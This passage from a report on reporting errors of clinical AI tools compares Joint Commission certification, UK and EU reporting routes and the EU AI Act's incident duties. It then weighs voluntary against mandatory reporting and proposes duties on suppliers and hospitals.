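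The Joint Commission followed the guidance with a voluntary certification, described in Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (June 2026). The certification's standards cover governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency. Outside reporting was one of the guidance's seven elements but is not one of these five headings, though it could fall under monitoring. As 24x7 notes, the certificate applies to the hospital and does not validate any AI product. A certified hospital may therefore have a good process for finding errors and still use an AI scribe that makes many errors.

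### The UK and the European Union

In England, incident reports from NHS hospitals go to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff and patients can also report medical device problems to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. Reporting is voluntary for staff, but manufacturers must by law report serious incidents. A hospital that suspects that the AI product itself is at fault should use both routes, because the national service is mainly for learning about care, while the MHRA can act against the product.

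Under EU device law, manufacturers must issue a safety notice when they take corrective action on a device, and national regulators publish these notices. Ren and colleagues found 179 notices about the AI devices in their study. Hospitals learn from these notices what a manufacturer has already decided to fix, so the notices come too late to be a first warning.

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them and report serious incidents. If a system appears to pose a serious risk, the hospital will have to suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

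### Should reporting be a duty?

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that people are more candid when they choose to speak. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, quoted in the blog post *Part 6 of the “Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification” series*, adds that a voluntary system avoids a regulatory burden that could hold back useful innovations. The best evidence for voluntary reporting comes from outside AI. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in large numbers, and confidential transfusion reports from British hospitals helped identify the risk from some donated plasma.

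A duty to report can also weaken legal protection. In the US, material that a hospital has to prepare for a regulator generally does not count as patient safety work product, even if the hospital sends a copy to its patient safety organization. A broad duty to report AI errors could therefore move candid accounts out of the protected system, and staff might write them more defensively.

Voluntary reporting is weak because hospitals can choose not to report. Those with the best safety teams are likely to report most, so a fault that mainly affects poorer hospitals may go unnoticed. Pennsylvania's rule is the strongest argument for mandatory reporting, because it brings in a great many reports and covers events that did no harm, which people are most likely to skip.

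Yet very few of those reports named AI as a cause, and the hospitals in the inspector general's study left out most of the events they were legally required to report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a review, lists similar barriers to reporting for medical devices in general. A legal duty might change a culture of not reporting, but it would not help a nurse recognise that a false diagnosis came from software.

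Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that many US provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that developers are best able to evaluate these devices. They have an obvious interest in this, but they are right that a developer can see complaints from every customer and knows when it changed the software. The developer still depends on users for the facts. In one report that Babic and colleagues describe, the maker of a glucose monitor could not investigate because the user refused to help.

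No study has compared voluntary with compulsory reporting of AI errors, but on present evidence a narrow duty on organisations looks more sensible than a broad one on staff. Suppliers would have to tell every customer about confirmed faults and relevant updates, and hospitals would have to report serious harm. Nurses and doctors could report everything else voluntarily, with legal protection. In the penicillin case, the nurse would file the same two-minute report as before. Once the supplier had confirmed the fault, it would have to warn the other hospitals using the scribe, including those where nobody had noticed a missing allergy.
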